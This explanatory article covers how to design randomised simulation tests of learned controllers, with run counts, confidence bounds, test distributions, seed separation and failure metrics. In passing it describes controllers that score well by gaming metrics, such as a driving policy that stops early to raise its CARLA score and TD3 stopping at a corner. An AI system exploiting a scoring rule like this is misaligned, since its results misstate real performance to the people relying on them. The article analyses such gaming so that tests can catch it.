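# Evaluating AI controllers in randomised simulation: how many runs, what horizons and which metrics make reliability claims credible

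## What does a randomised simulation test of a controller measure?

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads a running machine's sensors and chooses what the machine does next. Thermostats and autopilots are familiar examples. Many newer controllers are neural networks, which researchers also call policies. Engineers usually train them by trial and error in a simulator, a program that calculates how the machine and its surroundings would respond to each action. A trained network contains no list of rules that an engineer could check line by line, so engineers usually judge it by running it many times in a simulator under varied conditions and looking at the results.

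### The loop, and why one run says little

Every run goes round the same loop. The machine is in some state, the controller receives an observation of it, the controller picks an action, and the simulator works out the next state:

observation: o(t) = g(s(t)) + sensor noise
action: a(t) = π(o(t))
next state: s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t); θ)

Here π is the controller, θ is the set of physical parameters, such as mass or friction, and w(t) is the disturbance to the machine at step t. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* gives sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other agents as examples of disturbances. Because each action changes the next observation, a small difference at the start can shrink or grow. The outcome depends on the starting state, the parameters and the whole sequence of disturbances, and a single run tests only one combination of them.

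A recent comparison of controllers for an underwater vehicle shows how misleading one run can be. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) simulates a vehicle that follows a 10-metre L-shaped pipeline past rocks. Twenty times a second, the controller reads 25 numbers, including position, speed and distance to the nearest rock, and sets eight thrusters. A run succeeds if the vehicle comes within 0.30 m of the end of the route within 52 seconds. It fails if time runs out or if the vehicle hits a rock or the seafloor, comes within 1.0 m of the pipe, flips or leaves the permitted area. The team ran each controller once with the rocks in fixed places, then 30 times with the rocks and the starting position shifted slightly at random. Of the ten controllers tested, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and MPC show the range of results. The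 first three are learning algorithms, and MPC is a conventional method that plans ahead with a model of the vehicle.

| Controller | Run with fixed rocks | Successes in 30 randomised runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | completes the route | 30 | none printed | 0.146 m |
| MPC | completes the route | 24 | 62.7–90.5% | 0.177 m |
| DDPG | flips after 1.1 s | 19 | 45.5–78.1% | 0.375 m |
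| TD3 | stops at the corner | 0 | 0–11% | 0.055 m |

Anyone who saw only the run with fixed rocks would accept the MPC controller, which fails one in five randomised runs, and reject the DDPG controller, which completes most of them.

The TD3 controller has the best tracking error of all ten controllers but no successes. Chin and colleagues attribute this to calculating the error over only the part of the route that the vehicle travels. Under TD3, the vehicle follows the straight half almost perfectly, then stops at the corner and stays there until time runs out.

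The intervals in the table come from Wilson's method, a standard way to show how far an observed share may lie from the true one. The paper gives no intervals for the seven controllers that succeeded in every run, but the method applies to them too. By symmetry with TD3's interval of 0–11%, 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 89% or higher.

Thirty runs with confidence intervals is still more than much robotics research reports. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials their success rates are based on. For tests on physical robots, the most common count was 10 trials per condition. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on camera images and written instructions, reports that 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that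 none gave confidence intervals. Hardware trials take hours of somebody's time, which partly explains the low counts. Simulated runs take much less, so 30 is a small number for them.

### The terms, with an invented cooling plant

Suppose a learned controller runs a cooling plant. Every five minutes it reads temperatures and flow rates and sets the chillers, pumps and fans.

An episode is one simulated run. The horizon is the length of time an episode covers, which in this invented plant is one day, or 288 five-minute steps. A case is a named operating condition, and the plant's engineers have defined ten, each a combination of weather and load. Within a case, the simulator randomly draws the temperatures at midnight, the course of the weather, the sensor errors and the wear on a pump.

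A seed is the number that fixes such random draws. Reusing an evaluation seed reproduces the episode, so an engineer can replay a failure and study it. A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the network's initial weights, and so determines which controller training produces.

The test distribution is the probability distribution from which each test episode's starting state, disturbances and parameters are drawn. It includes the share of episodes that each case receives. A failure is an episode that breaks a stated safety limit or misses a stated goal. For the invented plant, an episode fails if the temperature exceeds its limit at any of the 288 steps.

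The engineers run 100 episodes in each of the ten cases. Three of the 1,000 episodes exceed the temperature limit, all in the hottest case.

### What the test estimates

Let X stand for everything that the random draws decide in one episode. (Some controllers choose their actions partly at random, and those draws belong in X as well.) Once the controller and the simulator are fixed, X settles the whole episode. Write F(X) = 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it does not, and C(X) for a cost such as the electricity used. The test then estimates two quantities:

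failure rate: p = the probability that F(X) = 1
average cost: J = the expected value of C(X)

The share of failed episodes estimates p, and the mean cost over the episodes estimates J. Both quantities are specific to one combination of controller, simulator and test distribution. If someone retrains the network, corrects the pump model or changes the mix of weather, the old runs estimate p and J for a combination that is no longer of interest.

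In the invented plant, the controller fails in 3 of 1,000 episodes, or 0.3%. All three failures occur among the 100 episodes of the hottest case, so the failure rate there is 3%. The overall figure describes a site where all ten cases are equally common, because the engineers chose to run 100 episodes of each. A site with longer heatwaves would have a higher failure rate with the same controller.

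### Three claims that need different evidence

The easiest claim to support is that a controller performs well on average. It requires a mean over enough episodes and a measure of how much results vary between them. A controller with a good average can still occasionally fail disastrously. In the invented plant, three overheated days among 1,000 would hardly change the average temperature or the electricity bill.

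The claim that a controller fails in less than a fraction p of episodes is about how often bad episodes occur, which average performance does not measure. To test the claim, engineers have to define failure before they look at the results, draw the episodes independently from the stated distribution, and count the failures. The observed share is still an estimate. Another 1,000 episodes of the invented plant might contain one failure or six, so the claim needs an upper confidence bound, a value calculated to lie at or above the true failure rate in, say, 95% of repeated tests.

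Simulated episodes alone do not show that the physical system is safe, however many are run. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) argues that the difference between simulated and real performance rules out rigorous statistical conclusions about real outcomes from simulation alone, even though the two often correlate well across many tasks. A claim about the physical system also requires comparing the simulator with the machine, checking whether the test distribution covers the conditions the machine will meet, and identifying what the simulator leaves out, such as a person who walks behind the vehicle.

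A project with a skid-steer loader, a compact construction machine with a bucket in front, shows how the evidence changes along the way. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in simulation to swing a five-tonne loader up from four wheels onto its two front wheels, balance it there, drive it about and set it down gently. The controller receives the loader's pitch angle and its rate of change, the wheel speed and the controller's own previous command, along with a short history of these inputs, and outputs a joystick command. For each training episode, the simulator drew a new arm position, centre of mass and inertia, and added sensor noise and random pushes.

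The team then evaluated each controller on 300 simulated episodes and calculated the mean reward (the score that training maximises) and the share of episodes that failed. They used 1,000 simulated episodes to map the states in which the manoeuvres begin and end. All 1,000 swing-ups passed a pitch of −30°, the angle at which a second controller takes over and steadies the machine.

The simulated score of 1,000 out of 1,000 rests on a loose criterion for success. Some of the episodes counted as successes ended at −52°, meaning the loader had tipped too far and landed on its bucket. The second controller, which was not running in that test, might have prevented some of these falls. On the physical loader, a swing-up counted as a success only if the machine ended up balancing on its front wheels, so the simulation and hardware results use different definitions of success.

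Lorentz and colleagues tested the loader on hardware at three arm angles. It succeeded in 11 of 11 trials at 28°, 12 of 12 at 31° and 11 of 14 at 34°. In the three failures it fell onto its bucket. Training had covered 29° to 31°, so all the failures came from above the trained range, where the raised arm makes the swing harder to stop. A pooled figure of 34 successes in 37 trials would be correct but would not show this pattern.

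The hardware trials are much better evidence about this loader than any number of further simulated episodes, but they fall well short of showing that it is safe. The team had fitted a bar at the back and extra wheels on the bucket to protect the machine if a manoeuvre went wrong, and the paper includes a disclaimer that it does not endorse attempting these manoeuvres outside the experiment.

### Where the variation comes from

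Two tests of nominally the same controller can disagree for several reasons, and running more episodes addresses only some of them. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of this by treating a score, for a given task and training settings, as a random variable that depends on chance events in both training and testing.

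Testing adds its own variation, because results differ from episode to episode even when the controller stays the same. With few episodes, this makes the measured success rate very uncertain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots that handle many tasks, runs each controller for 10 episodes per task. For a controller that succeeds about half the time, the 95% interval for its success rate on a single task is roughly ±30 percentage points.

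The training seed can matter just as much. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested four copies of one model on a low-cost physical robot arm. The copies learned from the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in their training seed. In 10 test episodes each, they failed to start moving 8, 7, 4 and 0 times. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, three training seeds per method were too few to show which method was better.

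Variation between training seeds matters for a claim about the training method, and for any assurance meant to survive the next retraining. It does not affect the failure rate of the one network that the owner of the hypothetical cooling plant will install. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) limits its intervals to uncertainty about the test episodes, given the training seeds that were run.

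Cases are another source. Some conditions are harder than others, for every controller or for some controllers only. The clearest separation of cases from the two kinds of seed comes from Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, who studied small networks that look for a ball in a grid world. That is a long way from a physical plant, but the arithmetic carries over. The study trained two kinds of network with 30 training seeds each, tested all 60 on the same 64 maps, and then replayed every trained network three more times with new random numbers. If a map plays the role of a case, the variance of an average score is

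σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed × map)/(S·M) + σ²(noise)/(S·M·R) + σ²(map)/M

for S training seeds, M maps and R replays of each map. The second term is there because a network from one seed may find a particular map easy while its siblings do not. The last term applies when the claim extends to maps outside the test set.

As the divisors show, more replays shrink only the noise term. Extra training seeds do not shrink the map term. For one of the two kinds of network, Reveron-Fonseca found that term so large that estimating the network's success rate on new maps to within 5 points would require more maps, however many seeds were used.

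The amount of replay noise also depends on the measure. Replay noise made up 16% of the differences between seeds in the share of maps solved at the end of training for one kind of network, and 37% for the other. It made up 76% of the differences in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had "acquired" the task. Replaying the same saved networks reversed that verdict for 8 of 30.

The formula does not include the difference between simulator and reality, because every run in the sum comes from the same simulator. All the episodes share this error, so averaging does not reduce it. The error can also be in either direction. The physical loader balanced at a pitch about 2° smaller than the simulated one and coped with the difference. Abuelsamen cites a much larger discrepancy from AutoEval, a system for automated robot testing, in which one controller succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation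 and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

The invented cooling-plant test varies the episodes and cases but uses one trained network and one simulator throughout. A million more episodes would give a very precise estimate of the failure rate in the hottest case, but would not show how retraining changes that rate, or whether the real chillers lose capacity in extreme heat faster than the simulated ones.

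## What should be varied from one episode to the next?

The engineers of the invented cooling plant are uncertain about several quantities, including how much capacity the chillers lose in extreme heat. To build a test distribution, they list every uncertain quantity, give each one a range and a source, and work out which ones vary together. Then they decide which to hold fixed in named cases and which to draw at random.

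### From a list of unknowns to a distribution

What to vary depends on the machine. For robots that handle objects, *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes varying the objects' positions and number, the surface textures, the lighting, and the camera's position and angle. *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements* (2025) uses a simulated flexible spacecraft with 43 uncertain mechanical parameters. Of these, 42 follow a normal distribution truncated at three standard deviations, and the other, an angle, is uniformly distributed over its range.

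The shape of the distribution determines how often a test samples extreme values. Each of the spacecraft's normally distributed parameters falls in the outer third of its range, on either side, in about 4% of draws, compared with 33% for the uniformly distributed angle. A given pair of the normally distributed parameters is that far out in only about one draw in 540, and no draw goes past the cut-off.

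For the cooling plant, the finished list might look like this (all entries are invented):

| Quantity | Range | Source | Treatment in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of weather and load | ten combinations | site records | named cases |
| Midnight temperature, course of the day | spread recorded for such days | site records | drawn for every episode |
| Sensor noise | ±0.5 °C | sensor datasheet | drawn for every episode |
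| Pump wear | new to due for replacement | maintenance log | drawn for every episode |
| Chiller capacity lost per degree above 35 °C | 1–3% | manufacturer's estimate | fixed at several values |

The source column matters because a range can be anything from a guess to a measurement. In its handbook for models and simulations, NASA (2026) distinguishes notional inputs, experts' estimates, values specified in requirements, values derived from physics and values measured on the real system. Even a measured range can be too narrow, because small samples typically understate the true variability. NASA's example is somebody who times a drive on a few sunny days and misses the effect of rain. Similarly, site records from three mild summers would understate the cooling plant's hottest case.

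Drawing every quantity separately also assumes that the quantities are independent. Suppose one day in ten is very hot and one day in ten has a very heavy load. Independent draws combine the two on one day in a hundred, but if the heat causes the load, the combination could occur on one day in ten. *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (2026) discusses this for drone parts. Manufacturing tolerances in the motor and the battery are independent, but both parts work at the same air temperature, so a model should use one shared temperature for both. Where engineers know only that two quantities tend to rise together, NASA suggests sampling them jointly, for instance with a copula, which is a function that links separate distributions into a joint one.

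### Quantities that vary and quantities that are fixed but unknown

The weather varies from day to day, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. The installed chillers' capacity loss stays roughly the same, but nobody knows its value yet, so that uncertainty is epistemic. A simulator can draw both the weather and the capacity loss at random, but the resulting average is easy to misread.

Let e stand for the fixed but unknown quantities and X for everything that varies from run to run. The failure rate is then a function of e:

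p(e) = the probability that F(X, e) = 1, with e held fixed

*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) writes the failure probability in this form. Because e is uncertain, the failure probability is uncertain too.

Suppose the invented plant overheats on every hot day if its chillers lose more than 2.9% of capacity per degree, and on none if they lose less. The engineers draw a new loss rate for each episode, uniformly between 1% and 3%. About 5% of the hot-day episodes fail, so the engineers report that the controller fails on one hot day in twenty.

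If the uniform range fairly represents what the engineers know, there is a 95% chance that the plant never overheats and a 5% chance that it overheats on every hot day. Treating the pooled 5% as an independent daily failure rate would give a 79% chance of at least one failure over 30 hot days, when the chance is really 5%. It would also make 30 failures in a row seem practically impossible, when that chance is also 5%.

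A company that owns many plants with different chillers can use the average to predict that about one plant in twenty will perform badly. But if all the plants have the same model of chiller and the manufacturer's estimate is wrong, they will all overheat.

*Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) notes that ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which draws all inputs at random, implicitly treats missing knowledge as random variation. NASA acknowledges that it is usually easier to treat an uncertainty as aleatory (random), but warns that a wrong classification can produce very misleading results.

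Engineers can fix this problem by using two loops. The outer loop fixes e, and the inner loop runs many episodes at that value with X drawn at random. The engineers then report how p(e) changes with e. In 100 hot-day episodes at each capacity loss, the invented plant would fail 0 times at 1%, 0 times at 2% and 100 times at 3%.

*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to the NASA Langley Uncertainty Quantification Challenge* (2020) applies the same idea to a test problem from a NASA research centre. It estimates the lowest and highest failure probability over all the values of e that remain plausible given the data. The gap between them can be wide, and running more episodes at each value does not narrow it. Observing the system narrows it by ruling out values of e, and fewer candidates remained plausible as the number of observed outputs grew.

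Some quantities belong to both kinds. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026) works on another Langley problem, with five uncertain inputs. One is an unknown constant between 0 and 1, and one varies at random with a fully known distribution. The other three also vary at random, but the parameters of their distributions are unknown, including the correlation between two of the inputs. Together, the five inputs involve eight fixed but unknown numbers. The cooling plant's weather is similar, because the days vary at random around a local climate that is known only roughly from site records.

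### Sluggish and sporty rockets

In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard describe how engineers handled this problem for Ares I, a NASA rocket then in development. They sort the unknowns into those engineers can resolve before launch day, those they can resolve on launch day and those that remain at lift-off. Before launch day, engineers weigh the parts, fire the upper-stage engine on a test stand and estimate the first stage's burn rate from a small test motor. On launch day, they learn the temperature and most of the wind in time to adjust the trajectory or call off the launch.

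Hanson and Beard therefore do not draw a new rocket for every run. They construct a few fixed rockets near the edges of what the factory might deliver, such as a "sluggish" one (heavy and slow) and a "sporty" one (light and fast). To do so, they first calculate how strongly an output z, such as payload or peak aerodynamic pressure, responds to each property xᵢ of the rocket. If the properties vary independently with standard deviations σᵢ, the spread of the output is approximately

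σ(z)² = Σ (∂z/∂xᵢ · σᵢ)²

The target for the extreme rocket is n·σ(z) away from the nominal value. For a level that 99.73% of rockets stay below, n is 2.782. Many combinations of properties reach the target, and Hanson and Beard choose the one with the highest joint probability. The resulting rocket could plausibly exist and is far more likely than one with every property set to its worst value at once.

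They then plan a trajectory for each rocket and combine the rockets with launch months and missions. These combinations serve as named cases. The sluggish rocket must lift its payload in the coldest month, and the sporty rocket must withstand the loads and heating of a summer launch, when the solid first stage burns fastest. Within each combination, the simulator samples only the quantities still unknown on flight day.

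Pooling all the runs would hide the difficult rockets. Suppose engineers build the structure to withstand the load that 99.865% of pooled runs stay below. Most of those runs involve rockets near the average, so fewer than 99.865% of the sporty rocket's flights would stay below that load. Hanson and Beard warn that the success rate of an extreme rocket might be much lower.

Hanson and Beard make an exception to their rule for several properties that mainly affect flight control, such as how fuel sloshes in the tanks. These properties are also fixed but unknown, but modelling a separate rocket for every combination of them would require far more runs, and their effects interact nonlinearly. Hanson and Beard therefore leave them in the random draws, and advise engineers also to take them out and test them one at a time. If the rocket is very sensitive to one of them, the design still has to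 work when that property has a bad value.

A test of a learned controller can use most of this approach, as long as the simulated controller receives the same information as the real one. Planning a separate trajectory for the sluggish rocket is fair because the launch team will know it is sluggish. If technicians will measure the cooling plant's chillers and enter the results into the controller, the simulator should supply those values too. Otherwise, the controller has to cope with the whole range of possible values without being told which ones apply.

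### How often should each case appear?

Once the cases are defined, the engineers have to divide the episodes among them. Suppose the cooling plant's hottest case occurs on 2% of days, and the true failure rates equal those observed earlier, 3% in that case and zero in the other nine.

If the engineers sample each case as often as they expect it to occur in operation, 20 of 1,000 episodes fall in the hottest case. The overall share of failures directly estimates the site's failure rate, which is 0.06%, or one overheated day in about 1,700. But 20 episodes provide little information about the hottest case. There is a 54% chance that none of them fails, and the engineers would then see a perfect score.

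Equal sampling, which the engineers used earlier, cuts the chance of missing the problem to about 5%. It suits claims that the controller works in every listed condition. But the raw total of 0.3% is five times the true figure for this site, so the engineers have to weight the cases by how often they occur. They can change the weights for another site without rerunning the simulations. Equal sampling also makes comparisons between controllers fairer. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes drawing starting conditions without replacement, so that every controller is tested on each type equally often. Purely random draws might give one controller more of the hard ones.

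Deliberate stress conditions serve another purpose. The engineers might stop a pump during a heatwave while one sensor is stuck. They may have no idea how often that happens, so the results cannot support a failure rate for normal operation. They can show whether the controller copes with that particular combination, which random sampling might never produce. (An automated search for failures goes further in this direction.)

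Regulators seem to want automated driving assessed in both ordinary and abnormal conditions. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which accompanies the rules, covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations.

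A project can use all three designs on the same controller, but it should keep their results separate, because a failure rate pooled across ordinary days and staged emergencies does not estimate any meaningful quantity.

### A standard score that hides most of the table

Leaving a quantity out of the test distribution can matter more than getting its range slightly wrong. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The paper uses LIBERO-Object, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks in which a robot arm picks up a named object and puts it in a basket. Each task has 50 standard starting states. In six of the tasks, the target object starts in exactly the same place in all 50 states, and in the other four its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm. These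 positions are also within 4.8 mm of where the object starts in the benchmark's training demonstrations.

Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm and changed nothing else. Five moves in each of ten tasks gave 50 new conditions, and every model attempted each condition 60 times, from 20 starting states with three evaluation seeds each. A moved object might be out of reach or jammed against another one, and a failure there would not be evidence about the model. They therefore used a separate model, VLA-JEPA, as a reference and kept only the 27 conditions in which it succeeded at least 75% of the time.

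| Model | Success from standard starts | Success from the 27 moved conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

π0.5 and X-VLA appear to perform equally well from the standard starting positions, but when the object starts a few centimetres away from its standard position, one still succeeds most of the time while the other usually fails.

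The models in the table carried out ten predicted actions before taking a new observation. With its default of 50 actions, π0.5 succeeds in only 40.2% of the moved conditions. Settings like this are part of the controller, so a test should use the same ones as the real robot.

Further training can make the problem worse without affecting the standard score. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on single tasks, using demonstrations that a scripted controller had recorded from the standard starts. Success from the moved positions fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe. In one task, it fell from 93.3% to 34.7% while the standard score stayed at 100%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the demonstrations. After training on the benchmark's own human demonstrations, π0.5 lost only 6.6 percentage points on average, though this loss was not visible in the standard score either.

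The reference model makes the comparison fairer, but it also limits what the percentages mean. VLA-JEPA's success is good evidence that a condition is solvable, but not that every starting state within it is. The selection may drop positions that another controller could handle, because VLA-JEPA's failure does not show that a condition is impossible. The percentages also depend on how often the reference must succeed. X-VLA's 22.1% falls to 15.7% if that threshold is 50%, and rises to 36.1% if it is 90%.

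The ranking of the models is much more robust than the percentages. Ide and colleagues repeated the selection with other reference models and thresholds, and 90 of 92 differences between pairs of models kept their sign. With the object moved to a fresh set of positions, the gap between π0.5 and X-VLA was 67.6 points, compared with 67.3 originally. These results all come from simulation, and the tests moved only one object.

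Tests of a physical system's reliability should include conditions that no controller could handle. If a heatwave is too severe for any controller, the building still overheats, so that day should count towards the failure rate.

### Keeping the test seeds apart

Even with a well-designed distribution, test results overstate reliability if the developers have already used the test episodes to improve the controller. Suppose the cooling-plant team trains 50 versions of its network, each with a true failure rate of 3% in the hottest case. They run every version on the same 100 episodes and keep the best. If the versions fail independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one has no failures. The team would install that version and report a perfect score, although it is no better than the other 49 and would fail in about three of 100 new episodes.

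Settings that do well on the seeds used for tuning can do poorly on new ones. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) shows this by tuning a randomised problem-solving program on a single problem, so that only the seeds differ between tuning and testing. It compares tuning on 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds and checks the results on 1,000 other seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best training settings for learned controllers can depend strongly on the tuning seeds, and recommended separate seeds for tuning and testing.

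A team needs three separate sets of seeds, one for training, one for choosing between versions, and one for a final test that nobody runs until the controller is final. If the final test reveals a failure and the team retrains to fix it, those seeds have become tuning seeds, and the next final test needs new ones. Keeping the old failures as a regression test is sensible, but they should not count towards the new failure rate.

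Fresh seeds protect only against fitting to particular episodes, not against fitting to a test distribution that is too narrow. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* When they redrew LIBERO's starting states with the benchmark's own generator, the success rates of three models changed by less than one percentage point. New task sequences from the official generator also made little difference on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks. But CALVIN's official test always puts the blocks in the same places. When they redrew those places from the range used in training, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14, and the two other models they report in detail lost 0.75 and 0.50 tasks.

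## What should count as success, failure and cost in an episode?

So far, a day at the invented cooling plant has counted as a failure if the temperature exceeds its limit at any of the 288 steps. By that rule, a day that runs 0.1 °C over the limit for five minutes counts the same as one that runs 5 °C over it for six hours. Whether that makes sense depends on what the heat damages, so the engineers have to decide what to measure before they run the test.

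### What one episode can yield

Each of the usual measures leaves something out:

| Measure | At the invented plant | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | comfort, energy and penalties in one number | which part produced the number |
| Goal reached | rooms comfortable at closing time | everything before closing time |
| Limit broken | yes or no | how far, for how long, and any near misses |
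| Number of violations | times the temperature crossed the limit | that one crossing may last all afternoon |
| Depth | most degrees above the limit | how long the heat lasted |
| Duration | minutes above the limit | how hot it got, and whether it was one stretch |
| Smallest margin | closest approach to the limit | how often the temperature came that close |
| Energy or wear | electricity used, chiller starts | whether the plant cooled the building |
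| Time to failure | hours until the first violation | what happened afterwards |

Total cost does not show how long each violation lasts. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two simulated paths with similar total costs. One includes eight unsafe steps in a row, while the other never has more than three. They propose recording the longest unbroken violation as a share of the episode's length. They developed this measure for training, but it works just as well in a test. It suits a motor that tolerates short overloads but burns out in a long one. For a pressure vessel that may burst at the first peak, the depth of the violation matters more.

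A yes-or-no measure is still the natural basis for a failure rate, because engineers can count it, but it needs to be reported alongside other measures. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the success rate on Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark, does not depend on how severe a failure was. The smallest margin is also useful because it shows how close episodes without failures came to failing. A thousand days that all stay below the temperature limit are much less reassuring if half of them come within 0.1 °C of it.

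### How a controller can break the limit and still score higher

Engineers often report the total reward because the training software already calculates it. Suppose the cooling plant's reward adds 1 point for every step at which the rooms are comfortable and subtracts 10 for every step above the temperature limit (all figures are invented). On a hot day, a cautious controller keeps the rooms comfortable for 200 steps and never exceeds the limit, so it scores 200. An aggressive controller overloads a chiller and spends six steps above the limit, but it scores 220 because it keeps the rooms comfortable for 280 steps.

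cautious: 200 − 10 × 0 = 200
bold: 280 − 10 × 6 = 220

A larger penalty reverses the controllers' ranking on this day, but not necessarily on average. With a penalty of 100 per step, the bold controller scores 280 − 600 = −320 on its bad day. If it scores 280 on every other day, its average is higher than the cautious controller's 200 as long as it overheats the building on fewer than about 13% of days.

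Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, call such a break-even probability an indifference point, and use it to check how much risk a reward accepts. They examined reward functions from published research on learned driving. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. They then worked out how often a car could crash before parking would score better. By their rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine favoured driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

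Knox and colleagues discuss an argument for lenient penalties in training, which is that an inexperienced controller may learn never to move if crashes are penalised too heavily. But the training penalty need not decide whether the trained controller is acceptable. A test can measure crashes separately from other aspects of performance. For a heating system, for example, Eckel and colleagues find it more straightforward to treat comfort as a constraint and minimise energy than to add the two together.

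### Episodes that end too soon

Violations are counted only while the episode is running. Suppose the invented plant shuts itself down at 6 a.m. on a hot day and the simulator ends the episode there. The episode then has no recorded violations and very little electricity use. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) divides the number of unsafe steps by the length of the episode, which makes long and short episodes easier to compare. That division would not help here, because zero violations in 72 steps is still a rate of zero.

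Early endings also distort the total reward, raising it when the reward per step is negative and lowering it when it is positive. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny test tasks in which the controller can keep going until time runs out or end the episode. Ending at once gives the best total if every step earns −1 and the worst if every step earns +1.

The testers' stopping rule sometimes determines the reported result. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software package for research on safe learning, reports a safety cost of exactly 25.00 for some algorithms. Those episodes stop when the cost passes the limit of 25, so the figure does not show how much higher the cost would have risen.

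CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, had a score that rewarded stopping early. The score multiplied the percentage of the route completed by an infraction score, which started at 1 and shrank by a fixed factor with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, analysed a car that commits infractions at a steady rate. Its expected score is roughly

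100 · x · I^(xL)

where x is the fraction of the route completed, L is the route's length in kilometres, and I is the factor by which each kilometre shrinks the infraction score. For their own model, I was about 0.43. Driving two kilometres instead of one doubles x but multiplies the infraction score by 0.43, so the total falls by 14%. The best place to stop was about 1.2 km into a 10.3 km route.

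In a test, setting the car to stop after 1.5 km raised its driving score from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100, although the car drove no better than before and the share of the route it completed fell from 68.5% to 11.5%.

The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard wrote that such strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard", and changed the formula. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new infraction score as

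1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the weight for their severity. With a steady rate of infractions, the driving score now keeps rising with distance, though more and more slowly. That removes the reason to stop. It also means that a car which hits something every hundred metres gains by driving on, so the new score is no better suited to a claim about safety. Old results need care as well. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that earlier published results for two leading driving models relied on the old formula.

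### CORE-RL: failing an episode for either reason

A controller that stops early can look safe, and one that ignores the safety limits can look capable. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, published in October, close both loopholes with a combined definition. An episode fails if the controller misses the goal or if the total safety cost exceeds a budget d:

F = 1 if the goal is missed or Σ c(t) > d, and 0 otherwise

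The test is for a buyer who receives a controller from a vendor and cannot look inside it. The buyer defines the goal, the budget and the largest acceptable failure rate, then runs the controller and counts failures.

GS and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, a car, and a simple point-shaped robot. The car and the point robot have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They trained four controllers for each robot, using the algorithms PPO and TRPO and a "Lagrangian" version of each, which also tries to keep the average safety cost under a limit. Each controller then ran 10,000 episodes per setting with a budget of 100. The team accepted a controller only if the upper confidence bound on its combined failure rate was at most 5%, at 90% confidence. These are seven of the twelve results without added noise:

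| Robot and training | Misses goal | Exceeds budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 15.55% | 97.51% | 99.13% | 99.33% | rejected |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | accepted |
| Car, PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | rejected |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% | rejected |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | rejected |
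| Point, PPO-Lagrangian | 5.80% | 2.02% | 7.75% | 8.38% | rejected |
| Point, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | accepted |

The other five also failed. The car trained with PPO always reaches its goal, so it would pass a test of the task alone, but it exceeds the safety budget in almost one episode in five. The car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian would pass separate task and safety tests, each with the same 5% threshold. It fails the combined test because the two kinds of failure hardly ever occur in the same episode, so the combined failure rate is almost the sum of the two separate rates.

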